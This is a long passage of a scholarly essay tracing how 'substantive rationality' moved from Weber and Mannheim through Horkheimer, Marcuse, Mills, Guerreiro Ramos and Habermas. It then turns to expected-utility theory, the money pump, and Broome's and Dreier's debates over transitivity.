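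Tverdota traces much of the argument to the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, who had been Mannheim's friend and mentor in Budapest. In a 1923 essay, Lukács described the factory worker as a mechanical part fitted into an existing system that he must obey. He thought this fragmentation came from capitalism, which treats work as a commodity, and that it spread from the factory to law, administration and science. Mannheim kept the description but attributed the fragmentation to industrialisation instead, which Tverdota thinks separates it from its economic cause. If Lukács was right, changing who owns the factory could restore the worker's understanding, but on Mannheim's account it would not, unless it also changed how much of the planning the worker did. Mannheim accepted that the tendency towards rule by a minority might also appear under communism.

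### The book of 1940

Mannheim developed the lecture in a German book, *Mensch und Gesellschaft im Zeitalter des Umbaus*, which appeared in the Netherlands in 1935. The 1940 English version, *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction*, was much larger. The American sociologist Edward Shils translated it and Mannheim revised it. One part has the same title as the lecture and includes a section on the various meanings of "rationality", from which Tverdota quotes extensively.

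The main definitions changed only slightly. Substantial rationality became "the capacity to act intelligently in a given situation", still on the basis of one's own insight into how events are related, so the narrower meaning from the 1934 footnote remained in use. In the definition of functional rationality, the observer became someone trying to adjust himself to the series of actions. Mannheim also now described the calculability of the series as "consequent", as though it followed from the organisation. That fits the railway timetable but not the watchman with his dice, whose patrol is hard to predict because it is well organised.

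Mannheim changed his tone more than his definitions. In 1934 he wrote that functional rationalisation "releases" the average individual from having to think and take responsibility, which suggests that people might welcome it. In 1940 he wrote that it was bound to "deprive" the average individual of thought, insight and responsibility. Both descriptions could be true of the same person. A new clerk, for example, might be glad to have a manual and find ten years later that he cannot work without it. But the two descriptions lead to different expectations about whether he would take his responsibilities back if offered them.

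Mannheim also changed his account of what the average person gives up when he joins an organised series of actions. In the lecture it was part of his "intellectual emancipation", and in the book it is part of his "cultural individuality". Tverdota gives the later wording considerable weight, arguing that substantial rationality depends on the experience that members of a particular community share. That may describe what Mannheim had come to believe by 1940, but it is not part of either definition. A newcomer with no ties to a town could have excellent insight into why its bank was about to fail.

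Lewis Coser (1962), an American sociologist, used Mannheim's argument against an optimistic view of modern life when he reviewed a book by an author named White. White held that complaints about the meaninglessness of modern life rested on a misunderstanding, because people now had a wider choice of ways to live and those who found their work meaningless forgot that they could change jobs. Coser replied that this was like telling a man who complained about his pork chop that the cafeteria had many other unappetising dishes. He then quoted Mannheim's definitions and suggested that organised but bewildered people might be ripe for "a new Genghis Khan with a television set". Coser was right that having many jobs to choose from does not make any of them worth doing. But he gave no evidence that people's judgement had declined, and Mannheim's only evidence was the events of the early 1930s.

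### Demanding work and flexible minds

Mannheim claimed that people who have little need to judge for themselves at work gradually lose the ability to do so. This part of his explanation can be checked separately from any claim about dictators. Two American researchers, Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, studied a similar question for several decades, though they did not set out to test Mannheim, and their measures do not correspond exactly to either of his kinds of rationality.

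They were interested in the substantive complexity of work. A job is substantively complex if it involves, for example, analysing information, negotiating with people or solving problems whose outcome is hard to predict. This use of "substantive" is unconnected with Weber's. Their early research found that twelve conditions of men's jobs were related to how the men thought and felt, including outside work. But a comparison made at a single time cannot easily show whether complex work makes people more flexible thinkers or flexible thinkers get the complex work.

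Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, used data on men from 1964 and again from 1974. They first had to separate real changes from measurement error. A man who scores 46 on a test and 54 ten years later may have become a better thinker, or he may have slept badly before the first test. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates what several imperfect indicators of the same quality have in common. They could then compare the estimates for the two years.

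In a simplified form, their causal model has two equations:

*later flexibility = a × earlier flexibility + b × complexity of work + other influences*

*later complexity = c × earlier complexity + d × flexibility + other influences*

The letters stand for the strength of each effect. If employers only sorted people into jobs that suited them, *d* would be above zero and *b* would be zero. If jobs shaped people but people's minds had no effect on their careers, *b* would be above zero and *d* would be zero. Kohn and Schooler found effects in both directions. After correcting for measurement error, they also found that both qualities were very stable over the ten years, especially intellectual flexibility. A man's flexibility in 1964 therefore predicted his flexibility in 1974 well, but the demands of his work still made a difference.

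*Job Conditions and Personality* (Kohn and Schooler, 1982) extended the analysis to more working conditions and more aspects of personality. It concluded that people generalise what they learn at work to the rest of their lives. It also found that flexible thinkers and self-directed people moved over time into more responsible jobs, with more freedom to decide how to do them. *The Continuing Effects of Substantively Complex Work on the Intellectual Functioning of Older Workers* (Schooler, Mulatu and Oates, 1999) followed up the research for another twenty years, with a nationally representative sample of employed men and women, and found that work and intellectual functioning still affected each other.

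These findings support Mannheim's claim about the loss of judgement more than evidence of an effect in only one direction would have. If one of two equally able school-leavers works in a stockroom with fixed instructions, and the other repairs machines that break down in a different way each time, the repairer will probably be a slightly more flexible thinker after some years. That makes him a little more likely to get a job with still more room for judgement, which will in turn affect how he thinks. A gap can therefore open between people who began as equals, although it would probably open slowly, because a person's flexibility is very stable over time. The research followed individuals whose jobs were already part of a modern economy. They were not assigned to those jobs at random, so some unmeasured difference between them could account for part of the result.

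But the research also gives a reason to doubt that organisation itself dulls people. A surgical operation is highly rational in the functional sense, because everyone has a set task and the surgeon must be able to rely on the anaesthetist. The anaesthetist also has to notice small changes in the patient and decide quickly what they mean. If complexity is what keeps her mind flexible, functional rationalisation will do harm only when it removes such decisions from people's work. Industrialisation removed them from many jobs, as when machines replaced skilled weavers, but it also created jobs for engineers. Mannheim's conclusion depends on which effect was larger between 1850 and 1934, and Kohn and Schooler's data cannot show this.

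A person can also think flexibly without understanding a particular situation. An engineer who solves difficult problems all day may do very well on any test of intellectual flexibility. But when prices double in a week, he may understand the cause no better than the stockroom clerk does, and may vote for the same candidate.

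## Critics of reason confined to means, 1941–1981

Suppose an officer tells Mannheim's private that the real purpose of his fires is to draw a column of refugees off the road so that the regiment can take their carts. The private now understands the situation as well as the officer does, so by Mannheim's definition he has the substantial rationality he lacked before. Mannheim's two terms do not cover whether he should light the fires.

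Between 1941 and 1981, several writers used Mannheim's or Weber's picture of people inside large organisations to ask who judges what the organisations are for. They also changed the vocabulary, so that by 1981 "substantive rationality" could mean the ability to tell good ends from bad ones. Neither Weber's use of that phrase nor Mannheim's use of "substantial" had that meaning.

### The motorist and the map

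Herbert Marcuse belonged to the Institute for Social Research, a group of mostly Marxist scholars. The group left Frankfurt when the Nazis took power, and later settled at Columbia University in New York. Marcuse published *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* in the Institute's journal in 1941, and the essay is reprinted in his collected papers, *Technology, War and Fascism* (1998).

Marcuse starts from an ideal of the individual that he dates to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Such a person worked out for himself what was truly in his interest, which might differ from what he wanted, and judged his society by his conclusions. Marcuse thought this ideal needed an economy in which many people lived by their own work. A cabinetmaker with a workshop, for example, decided what to make and learned from his sales whether anyone needed it. Then mechanised firms drove him out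 of business. His son works in a furniture factory and has to meet the firm's standards of efficiency. He can still use his intelligence, but only to find the best way of reaching "a goal which he did not set".

Marcuse called this way of thinking technological rationality, and illustrated it with a man driving to a distant place. The man takes his route from a highway map. Signs show him where to stop and which view to admire, and someone has built a parking space at the best spot. All of this really is for his comfort and safety, so he does best to follow the directions, and anyone who insisted on his freedom to ignore them would be a crank. Marcuse thought modern industry as a whole had become like this, so convenient and efficient that protest against it looked irrational even to those who might have protested.

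Marcuse took from Weber the observation that bureaucracy grows along with mass democracy. His account of how workers adapt themselves to machines owes most to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, though it closely resembles what Mannheim called self-rationalisation. Unlike Mannheim's soldier, who does not know the aim of what he is doing, Marcuse's motorist knows where he is going and why the signs are there. Marcuse's complaint was that the motorist has lost critical rationality, the habit of judging the whole arrangement by his own standards.

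The motorist is a weak example of this loss. He chose his own destination, and a person who thinks for himself can still trust a map. Although it would be silly to protest against a road by ignoring its signs, people can sensibly campaign against building it through their village. Marcuse has to show that people stop seeing such a campaign as sensible, and his account of the labour movement gives him better evidence. Unions and workers' parties began by criticising the economic system. As they grew, they acquired bureaucracies and came to bargain for a larger share of what the system produced. They kept words such as "liberty" in their programmes but used them in the competition for control. This is a believable account of how an organisation can lose its original aim, but the members may have thought about it and preferred higher wages to a revolution. To rule that out, Marcuse would have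 to know what their true interest was.

He did not blame machines. He saw in Nazi Germany that a highly efficient economy could serve terror and scarcity, but he thought the same techniques could also reduce toil. He saw a democratic tendency in them, because standardised work made it easier for one person to do another's job. A public bureaucracy under democratic control might then protect people against private interests. Critical ideas could also lose their force. The claim that everyone has inalienable rights began as a criticism of society, but people often used it later to defend the concentration of power.

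### If reason only serves

Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director, described the political danger more bluntly in *End of Reason*, an essay from the same volume of the journal. He wrote that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks. They were rational enough to build them, and they expect everyone else to be rational enough to give way.

He turned this into a general account of reason in lectures at Columbia in 1944 and then in *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947), which distinguishes subjective from objective reason. Subjective reason is the ability to classify, infer and calculate, which people use to fit means to purposes they more or less take for granted. If they examine a purpose at all, they ask only whether it helps to preserve themselves or their community. Objective reason belongs to an older view, which Horkheimer finds in Plato, Aristotle, medieval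 scholasticism and German idealism. On that view, the world has a rational order that includes human aims, and a life is reasonable to the degree that it fits that order.

For example, a woman may wonder whether to give up her job to nurse her father. With subjective reason she can work out how this would affect his comfort, her savings and her conscience. With objective reason, if there is such a thing, she could also ask what place the care of parents has in a good human life, whatever she stands to gain. The older philosophers regarded subjective reason as a limited part of objective reason.

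Horkheimer comments on Mannheim's terms in a footnote, saying that the difference between his own two concepts resembles "to a certain degree" the difference between functional and substantial rationality in the school of Max Weber. He complains that Weber had no idea of any rationality, even a "substantial" one, "by which man can discriminate one end from another". Mannheim had used substantial rationality to mean insight into facts, but Horkheimer expects it to determine which ends people should pursue. The 1944 lectures may have made this change in meaning easier to miss. Schmidt (2007), in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, describes the contrast in the lectures as one between formal and substantive reason. Horkheimer was applying to reason itself the adjectives that Weber had used for economies.

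The complaint about Weber is only partly fair, because Weber's farmer did choose between his field and his daughter's schooling. But he chose only by wants or values he already had, and Weber offered him no way to find out whether those were the right ones.

Horkheimer's main argument, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum would later bring to bear on computers, runs in six steps:

1. All that reasoning can do for action is to find means that suit a given end.
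2. To call an aim reasonable is therefore to say that it is good for something else.
3. So we can call one aim more reasonable than another only if both serve a third aim, which makes them means.
4. A final end serves no further aim, so no final end is more reasonable than any other.
5. Political ideals such as justice and freedom are final ends.
6. Nobody can therefore give a reasoned objection to any political aim, including dictatorship.

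Horkheimer does not accept the first step himself. He thinks that most modern people do, and he wants them to see where it leads.

The first step leaves out some functions of reasoning that even people who distrust reason accept. Hume allowed that correcting a belief can remove a desire that rests on it, and Weber thought a scholar could test a politician's position for consistency. A minister who says that he wants a free press, but also that no newspaper may criticise him, is being inconsistent, which is not a mistake about means. Horkheimer can hardly object to including these functions, since he counts inference and deduction as part of subjective reason.

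The second and third steps follow from the first as he states it. Adding consistency does give people another way to compare aims, because they can ask which of them fit together, but it does not help much. A tyrant who wants only power may be entirely consistent and have no false beliefs about what power is like. The fourth step therefore still holds for ends like his. Hume reached the same conclusion with his example of the man who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

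The fifth step is the weakest, because people want political arrangements largely for what they expect from them. A shopkeeper may support a general's coup because he thinks the general will end corruption, and anyone can answer him with the record of other generals. Horkheimer was aware of this. He says many people once accepted institutions based on human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace, and he feared what would happen when powerful groups no longer found the instrument useful. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the sixth step. Reasoning about means can defeat many political aims, but not the aim of someone who knows what dictatorship involves and wants it for its own sake or for what he will gain from it.

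Horkheimer also makes a stronger claim, that powerful groups with a real chance of setting up a dictatorship "would simply be foolish not to take it". This does not follow, even from the first step. A steel manufacturer who cares about his neighbours' freedom serves his own ends by leaving parliament alone. Horkheimer reaches the stronger claim only because he builds self-preservation into subjective reason, but a person can choose means well without being selfish. Most citizens would also lose by a dictatorship, so they have excellent means-to-an-end reasons to resist it. Horkheimer grants this when he says that the badness of dictatorship would be "rationally valid only for those who are not its beneficiaries", but these citizens still lack an argument that ought to move the dictator too.

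Horkheimer overstates his case again when he criticises Bertrand Russell, who held that ethical judgements have no property like truth but went on condemning what he found horrible. Horkheimer thinks that, to be consistent, Russell would have to admit that no action is horrible. But Russell could consistently say that torture horrifies him and that he will do all he can to stop it. He would only have to give up the claim that a torturer who disagrees is mistaken.

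### A missing basis

Even if every step of Horkheimer's argument were sound, it would show only that the modern view of reason has an alarming consequence, not that the view is false. To refute it, he needed a way to establish that one final end is better than another, and the first reviewers of *Eclipse of Reason* noticed that he had not given one.

The friendliest of them, the American philosopher Arthur Murphy, admired the book's criticism of other philosophers but asked where people could find a rational basis for judging social ends. John Everett of Columbia thought Horkheimer's positive proposal, that rival philosophies criticize each other, was what balanced philosophers had always wanted. Glenn Negley of Duke University rejected the diagnosis as well. He disputed the claim that neutral, formal reason can serve any cause by citing a magazine's account of a report that had found no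 unethical research in Nazi Germany. This was poor evidence, since in August 1947 a court at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of murderous experiments on prisoners.

According to Schmidt, Horkheimer knew that the book lacked a positive doctrine. While revising the manuscript, he told his friend Friedrich Pollock that such a doctrine was what mattered and that nobody had yet written it. Horkheimer never wrote it either. In 1952 a New York department store was selling off the book for 59 cents.

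Horkheimer could not simply return to Plato or Aristotle. In one chapter he criticised both the Catholic philosophers of his day who wanted to revive the medieval version of objective reason and naturalists such as John Dewey, who looked to science instead. He had a more modest idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* traces through his whole career. In 1933 he wrote that the human striving for happiness is a natural fact that needs no justification. In notes from the late 1960s, he denied that anyone could form a positive conception of the good but suggested defining it as the attempt to abolish evil. This definition can guide politics, because people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that children should not starve. But it gives the dictator, whose case was Horkheimer's reason for finding subjective reason inadequate, no reason to care about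 other people's suffering.

### Contented and well organised

Oxford University Press sent Horkheimer's manuscript to several readers, including the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. In *The Sociological Imagination*, Mills (1959) takes much more from Mannheim than Horkheimer did. He quotes the soldier example from Mannheim's 1940 book and adds a modern counterpart, the brilliant scientist who does his assigned work without knowing that it will produce the first atom bomb. He also adopts Mannheim's idea of self-rationalisation.

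Mills used these ideas to challenge an assumption he attributed to both liberals and Marxists, that more rationality brings more freedom. He thought families, leisure and neighbourhoods were becoming as organised as factories, while ordinary people understood only their own small part of society. In his account, people who cannot see what is shaping their lives do the best they can where they are, at first putting up with their situation and in time no longer looking for a way out. Mills called the result "rationality without reason" and feared it would produce a "Cheerful Robot", someone who has adapted so completely that he is happy. He asked whether people could come to want this condition, and refused to assume that everyone has a deep urge for freedom that would prevent it.

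Mills adopts Mannheim's "substantial rationality" under the name "substantive reason" and ties it to freedom. He holds that people are free only if they have the chance to work out what the options are and argue over them before choosing. Doing as one pleases or picking from a given list is not enough. Suppose a company asks its typists whether they would like the new office painted green or blue. They have a choice of colour, but nobody has asked them whether the company should move at all. A typist who has never thought of raising that question is partway to becoming what Mills calls a "cheerful robot".

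Substantive reason in this sense goes beyond Mannheim's insight because it includes taking part in decisions, but it does not supply the objective ends Horkheimer wanted. Mills says moral judgement is merely a person's desire to generalise the values he has chosen. Mills treats reason and freedom themselves as values that Western social scientists have inherited and may affirm.

The cheerful robot is a problem for Mills because she has what she wants, so no fault in her choice of means explains what is wrong with her life. Mills could say that she would want something else if she understood her society better, but that is a prediction, and he offers no evidence for it. Kohn and Schooler later found that undemanding work makes people somewhat less flexible thinkers, which supports part of his fear but does not show that flexible thinkers want to be free. He could instead say that her life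 is bad even if understanding would not change her mind, but then he needs a standard that does not depend on what people choose.

Mills's scientist also shows how separate the two questions can be. Unlike him, the physicists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos knew what they were making. They understood its purpose and had a good idea of its effects, and some of them argued about whether anyone should use it. Since these physicists had the same trouble, it cannot be only ignorance.

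### Organisations in their place

The Brazilian sociologist Alberto Guerreiro Ramos brought the new meaning into the study of organisations in *The New Science of Organizations* (1981). He discussed Weber, Mannheim, Horkheimer and Habermas, but took his idea of reason largely from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who wanted to recover the classical Greek conception. For Guerreiro Ramos, substantive rationality is a power of the mind by which a person tells good from evil and true knowledge from false, and orders his life accordingly. He also equated it with Weber's value-rational action, but Weber distinguished the two, since a value-rational person in his sense may be devoted to a cause that other people find appalling.

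Guerreiro Ramos argued that theorists of organisation had mistaken the standards of the market for standards of human life in general. They measured a workplace by its output and assumed that a healthy person would find fulfilment there. He wanted to keep such workplaces but confine them to the tasks they do well, leaving room for other settings, such as associations of equals who govern themselves, or small groups and individuals doing creative work for its own sake. By this reasoning, a hospital laundry may judge its methods by cost per sheet, but an amateur choir that judged itself by cost would misunderstand its purpose.

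This proposal has the advantage that someone can accept it without settling which final ends are best. They need only notice that people have several kinds of final ends and that one measure does not suit them all. But Guerreiro Ramos claimed more than that for substantive rationality, and he did not explain how two people who both believe they have it could settle a disagreement about good and evil.

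The earlier example of the man who foresaw that the local bank would fail, and used this knowledge to buy his neighbours' houses cheaply, shows how much the meanings of the words had changed.

| Writer | Term | Meaning | Does the house-buyer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Substantive rationality | How far an economy satisfies some chosen standard of value | The term applies to economies, not to him |
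| Mannheim | Substantial rationality | Insight of one's own into a situation | Yes |
| Horkheimer | Objective or substantive reason | Judging ends by a rational order | No, if that order condemns exploiting others |
| Mills | Substantive reason | Independent reasoning that helps to shape society | Possibly |
| Guerreiro Ramos | Substantive rationality | Telling good from evil and living by it | No |

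The economist Herbert Simon gave "substantive rationality" yet another sense, in which it takes a person's goals as given.

### Testing ends by argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had worked at the Institute after its return to Frankfurt, thought that Horkheimer had undermined his own position, because if reason has become only an instrument of control, a critic cannot use it to justify the criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a common reading of Horkheimer's work in the 1940s, although he left hints of how to avoid the problem. Habermas offered a fuller solution in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981).

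He argued that Weber and his successors were wrong to begin with a single person pursuing a goal, because people also use reason to reach an understanding with one another. Suppose a farmer proposes at a village meeting that nobody should water gardens before sunset, because the well is low. His neighbours can challenge him in three ways. They may doubt that the well is low, that it is right for gardeners to bear the whole burden, or that he is sincere, since he may want the water for his own cattle. If he answers with reasons and is ready to change his mind, he is acting communicatively. If he lies about the well to get his way, he is acting strategically and treating his neighbours as things to manage.

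The second challenge, whether a rule is right, is the important one for Horkheimer's problem. Habermas held that people can test this by argument, just as they test claims of fact, if everyone the rule affects may take part and question anything, and if only the better argument decides, without threats or bribes. He called the ability to reach and revise agreements in this way communicative rationality. It allows people to judge some aims as well as means through a fair procedure, without first discovering a rational order in the universe. He expected less from argument about which kind of life is worth living than from argument about common rules, so the meeting could condemn a plan to poison the well more easily than a trip to collect a useless calendar.

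One objection to Habermas's procedure is that it depends on reasons it cannot supply. The villagers might agree, after a free discussion, that they may torment stray dogs for fun. If their agreement makes this right, the procedure can approve anything the participants happen to enjoy. If it does not, because they ignored the dogs' pain, then that pain counted against the practice before the discussion, and Habermas still has to explain why.

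He could reply that people can find good reasons only by hearing what survives criticism, and that the villagers should have let someone speak for the dogs. This is a strong defence of the meeting as a way of finding mistakes, especially those that someone has an interest in hiding. A dictator who silences his critics cannot claim that his views have survived criticism. But whoever speaks for the dogs will have to say that their suffering matters, and a villager who hears this and remains unmoved has broken no rule of discussion.

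## Decision theory and the attempt to leave goals unjudged, 1944–1996

Horkheimer and Habermas wanted reason to judge people's ends. Over the same decades, economists and mathematicians were working out how much they could say about rational choice without judging ends. They asked only whether a person's preferences were consistent, whatever she preferred. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, point out that formal treatments often use sums of money as examples, but the theory, like Weber's concept of instrumentally rational action, does not require self-interest.

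### From preferences to numbers

The central result comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who added a proof in 1947. People seldom know exactly what their choices will lead to, so the theory deals with lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An example is an operation with a 70 per cent chance of curing a patient and a 30 per cent chance of killing him.

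If a person likes lottery *p* at least as much as lottery *q*, we write *p* ≿ *q*. If she prefers *p* to *q*, we write *p* ≻ *q*. The mixture *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* gives her lottery *p* with probability *α* and lottery *r* otherwise. Modern versions of the theorem usually have four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | She can compare any two lotteries. | *p* ≿ *q* or *q* ≿ *p* |
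| **Transitivity** | If she likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, she likes *p* at least as much as *r*. | If *p* ≿ *q* and *q* ≿ *r*, then *p* ≿ *r* |
| **Continuity** | If she ranks *q* between *p* and *r*, she prefers some mixture of *p* and *r* to *q*, and prefers *q* to some other mixture of them. | If *p* ≻ *q* ≻ *r*, then *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* ≻ *q* ≻ *βp* + (1 − *β*)*r* for some *α* and *β* between 0 and 1 |
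| **Independence** | Mixing the same third lottery into *p* and *q*, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. | *p* ≿ *q* exactly when *αp* + (1 − *α*)*r* ≿ *αq* + (1 − *α*)*r*, for any *r* and any *α* above 0 |

The independence axiom implies, for example, that someone who prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin toss between coffee and cocoa to one between tea and cocoa.

A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number. If a lottery *p* leads to the outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is

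*EU(p) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)*

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem because the numbers represent the preferences. Only the zero and the size of the units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

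To see where the numbers come from, suppose a physician ranks her patient's recovery first, continued illness second and death third. We give recovery the number 10 and death the number 0, then ask her how high the chance of recovery must be, with death as the only alternative, for her to be indifferent between operating and leaving the patient ill. Continuity ensures that such a chance exists. If it is 60 per cent, continued illness gets the number 6. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with the mixture of recovery and death that she likes equally well, so every lottery reduces to a single chance of recovery, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance. *Measure of Morality* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of ethics, also relies on mixtures of the best and worst prizes in its proof.

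The numbers in the theorem only summarise what a person prefers. The theorem doesn't show that anybody does these sums, or that people want utility. A person may also prefer what is bad for her. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) says that he brushes his teeth thoroughly because he thinks this protects them, though his dentist has hinted that it is wearing them out. If the dentist is right, thorough brushing has the higher utility for Broome but is worse for him.

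### The physician's opposite

Suppose a man's preferences over lotteries are the exact reverse of a woman's. If hers satisfy the axioms, so do his. He can compare any two lotteries because she can, and his ranking has no cycles because hers has none. The mixtures that she places just above and just below a lottery *q* change places in his ranking, but *q* still lies between them. Mixing in a third lottery never changes his order because it never changes hers. His utility function is hers with the sign changed.

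The physician and Kant's poisoner, who has the opposite goal, must each decide whether to recommend the operation with the 70 per cent chance of a cure.

| | Physician | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of recovery | 10 | −10 |
| Utility of continued illness | 6 | −6 |
| Utility of death | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of operating | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7 |
| Expected utility of not operating | 6 | −6 |
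| Better choice | Operate | Do not operate |

Although only the operation could kill the patient, the poisoner does best to leave him ill, because the operation is too likely to cure him. If the risk of death rises to 45 per cent, operating is worth 5.5 to the physician and −5.5 to the poisoner, so the physician now does best to leave the patient ill and the poisoner does best to operate. Either of them can misjudge which choice serves his goal, and a statistician could correct both in the same way.

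The reversal proves that the axioms do not favour any goal over its opposite, but that alone would allow them to exclude both. The theorem's converse rules this out, because whatever numbers we give to the outcomes, the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms. Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger satisfies them if he gives the destruction of the world a higher number than the scratch. This is the best argument that good choice of means can be defined separately from the choice of goals, because the theory specifies good choice exactly without anyone having to say what is worth wanting.

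The axioms restrict the form that a person's values can take. Continuity requires even the witness who thinks she must never lie to accept some risk of ending up telling a lie, perhaps one in a billion, for a nearly certain acquittal. If she would accept no risk, no single utility function fits her preferences, though mathematicians can represent them by dropping continuity and ranking outcomes by a list of numbers instead of one. Completeness is also a doubtful requirement of reason, since a woman who cannot say whether she would rather be a nun or a soldier has made no obvious mistake. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem, describes independence as often the most controversial axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that rejecting independence has been central to the development of rival theories.

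### Three bicycles

Transitivity has fewer critics, and the well-known money pump argument supports it. Suppose a woman owns a red bicycle and has £100. She prefers a blue bicycle to a red one, a green one to a blue one and a red one to a green one, and in each case she would pay £5 to swap for the one she prefers. A dealer swaps her red bicycle for a blue one, the blue one for a green one and the green one for a red one, charging £5 each time. She now has a red bicycle again and £85. After six rounds of these three swaps, she has a red bicycle and £10.

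She might see what the dealer is doing and refuse to trade, which would save her money. But whichever bicycle she kept, she would still prefer another that she could have for £5. She might also never meet such a dealer. The money pump is therefore a more convincing argument that her preferences cannot guide her than that she will end up poor.

The argument suits anyone who wants to leave ends unjudged, because it doesn't depend on which colour the woman ought to like. She loses by her own standards, since she would rather keep her money. But the argument assumes that she regards the red bicycle she ends up with as the same thing as the one she started with.

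### Maurice's holidays

John Broome attacked that assumption in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He calls people extreme Humeans if they think that no preference or set of preferences can be irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference can be irrational, but think that some combinations are. On the moderate view, a person should not prefer the worse means when she has no other reason to choose it, and her preferences should be consistent, which requires them to be transitive. Most people who think that decision theory can avoid judging goals are moderate Humeans.

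*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains the preferences of Maurice, a man in an example from Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome over mountaineering because he enjoys looking cultured, and he prefers staying at home over visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering over staying at home because he does not want to look like a coward.

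This looks like the bicycles again, with home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering and mountaineering above home. Maurice replies that there are four outcomes here and not three. Staying at home instead of going to Rome is a pleasant week on the sofa, while staying at home instead of mountaineering is a week of feeling ashamed. He ranks them like this:

*home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering*

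That ranking has no cycle, and many people would accept Maurice's explanation. Broome leaves open whether Maurice is rational. He worries that anyone can make the same move, and he asks, "Where will it all end?"

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we describe each outcome by what she gave up for it, she prefers A-instead-of-B to B-instead-of-A, B-instead-of-C to C-instead-of-B, and C-instead-of-A to A-instead-of-C. That makes six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one of her choices. Transitivity only applies when two preferences have an outcome in common, so it doesn't apply to these choices. She could still violate it through her preferences between other pairs, such as A-instead-of-B and A-instead-of-C, but nobody can offer her a choice between those two. If she may prefer anything to anything, she can rank such pairs in whatever way avoids a cycle, and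 transitivity then excludes no pattern of choice.

The same thing can happen to independence. Suppose a father has one circus ticket and two children, and does not mind which of them gets it. He would still rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence implies that he should be indifferent, since the coin only mixes two outcomes he likes equally. He can reply that a ticket won in a fair draw is a different outcome from a ticket given as a favour. This is sensible, but a gambler who has misunderstood the odds could defend his bet in the same way.

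Broome sees two ways to stop this. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent when the difference does not justify a preference. Both rules allow shame to count as a difference if it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, but they rule out the claim that staying at home is worse when the alternative was a city whose name begins with R.

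Both rules require somebody to judge which differences are worth caring about, and a Humean refuses to make such judgements. Broome concludes that she has to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between options that a person could actually face. She must therefore either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean. His argument is powerful because he only has to show that a rational person must be indifferent between some outcomes, not that friendship is better than fame. Derek Parfit's examples of preferences that seem irrational in themselves would be enough, if those preferences really are irrational.

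### What Humeans can say

A Humean who wants to use the money pump to distinguish Maurice from the woman with the bicycles must already know which bicycles are the same to her. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering ticket, and a travel agent offers him first Rome, then a week at home and then mountaineering again, at £5 for each change. If each offer takes him by surprise, he will accept all three and end up where he began, £15 poorer. But if he knows that all three are coming, he will realise that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains, so he will pay £5 for Rome and stop there. The woman has no bicycle at which she would stop. However, she could claim that a red bicycle she got in exchange for a green one is a different thing from the red one she started with, and that the swap was worth the money.

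In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier says he hopes decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and he suggests finding out what Maurice cares about. According to Mamou, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about the relation between those two options. If Maurice has not noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and does not care, they are irrational. If he does care about the relation, he should be able to imagine an impossible choice between mountaineering and the guiltless week at home he would have had if the alternative were Rome, and he should prefer the week at home. Transitivity therefore still rules something out, because a person without that preference cannot defend circular preferences by saying he cares about the relation between the options.

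Mamou thinks that this test sometimes gives the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome is the outcome that needs dividing. She would still rather ski than stay at home, even when the alternative to home was Rome, so she fails Dreier's test although her preferences make sense. Dreier could repair the test by asking about every relation between the options. Mamou objects that people would then have to consider a great many imaginary choices. But it would usually be enough to ask about the one relation that the person says she cares about.

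A more serious difficulty is that Dreier's imaginary choices need a richer idea of preference than economists often use. By a common definition that Broome discusses, someone prefers A to B if she would choose A when given the choice. But nobody could give Maurice a choice between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering. If he has a preference between them, it must consist of something other than a tendency to choose, such as a feeling that one would be worse. This is a modest concession, since most people know which of two situations they would find more embarrassing. But a theorist who makes it can no longer tell whether someone is rational just by watching what she chooses.

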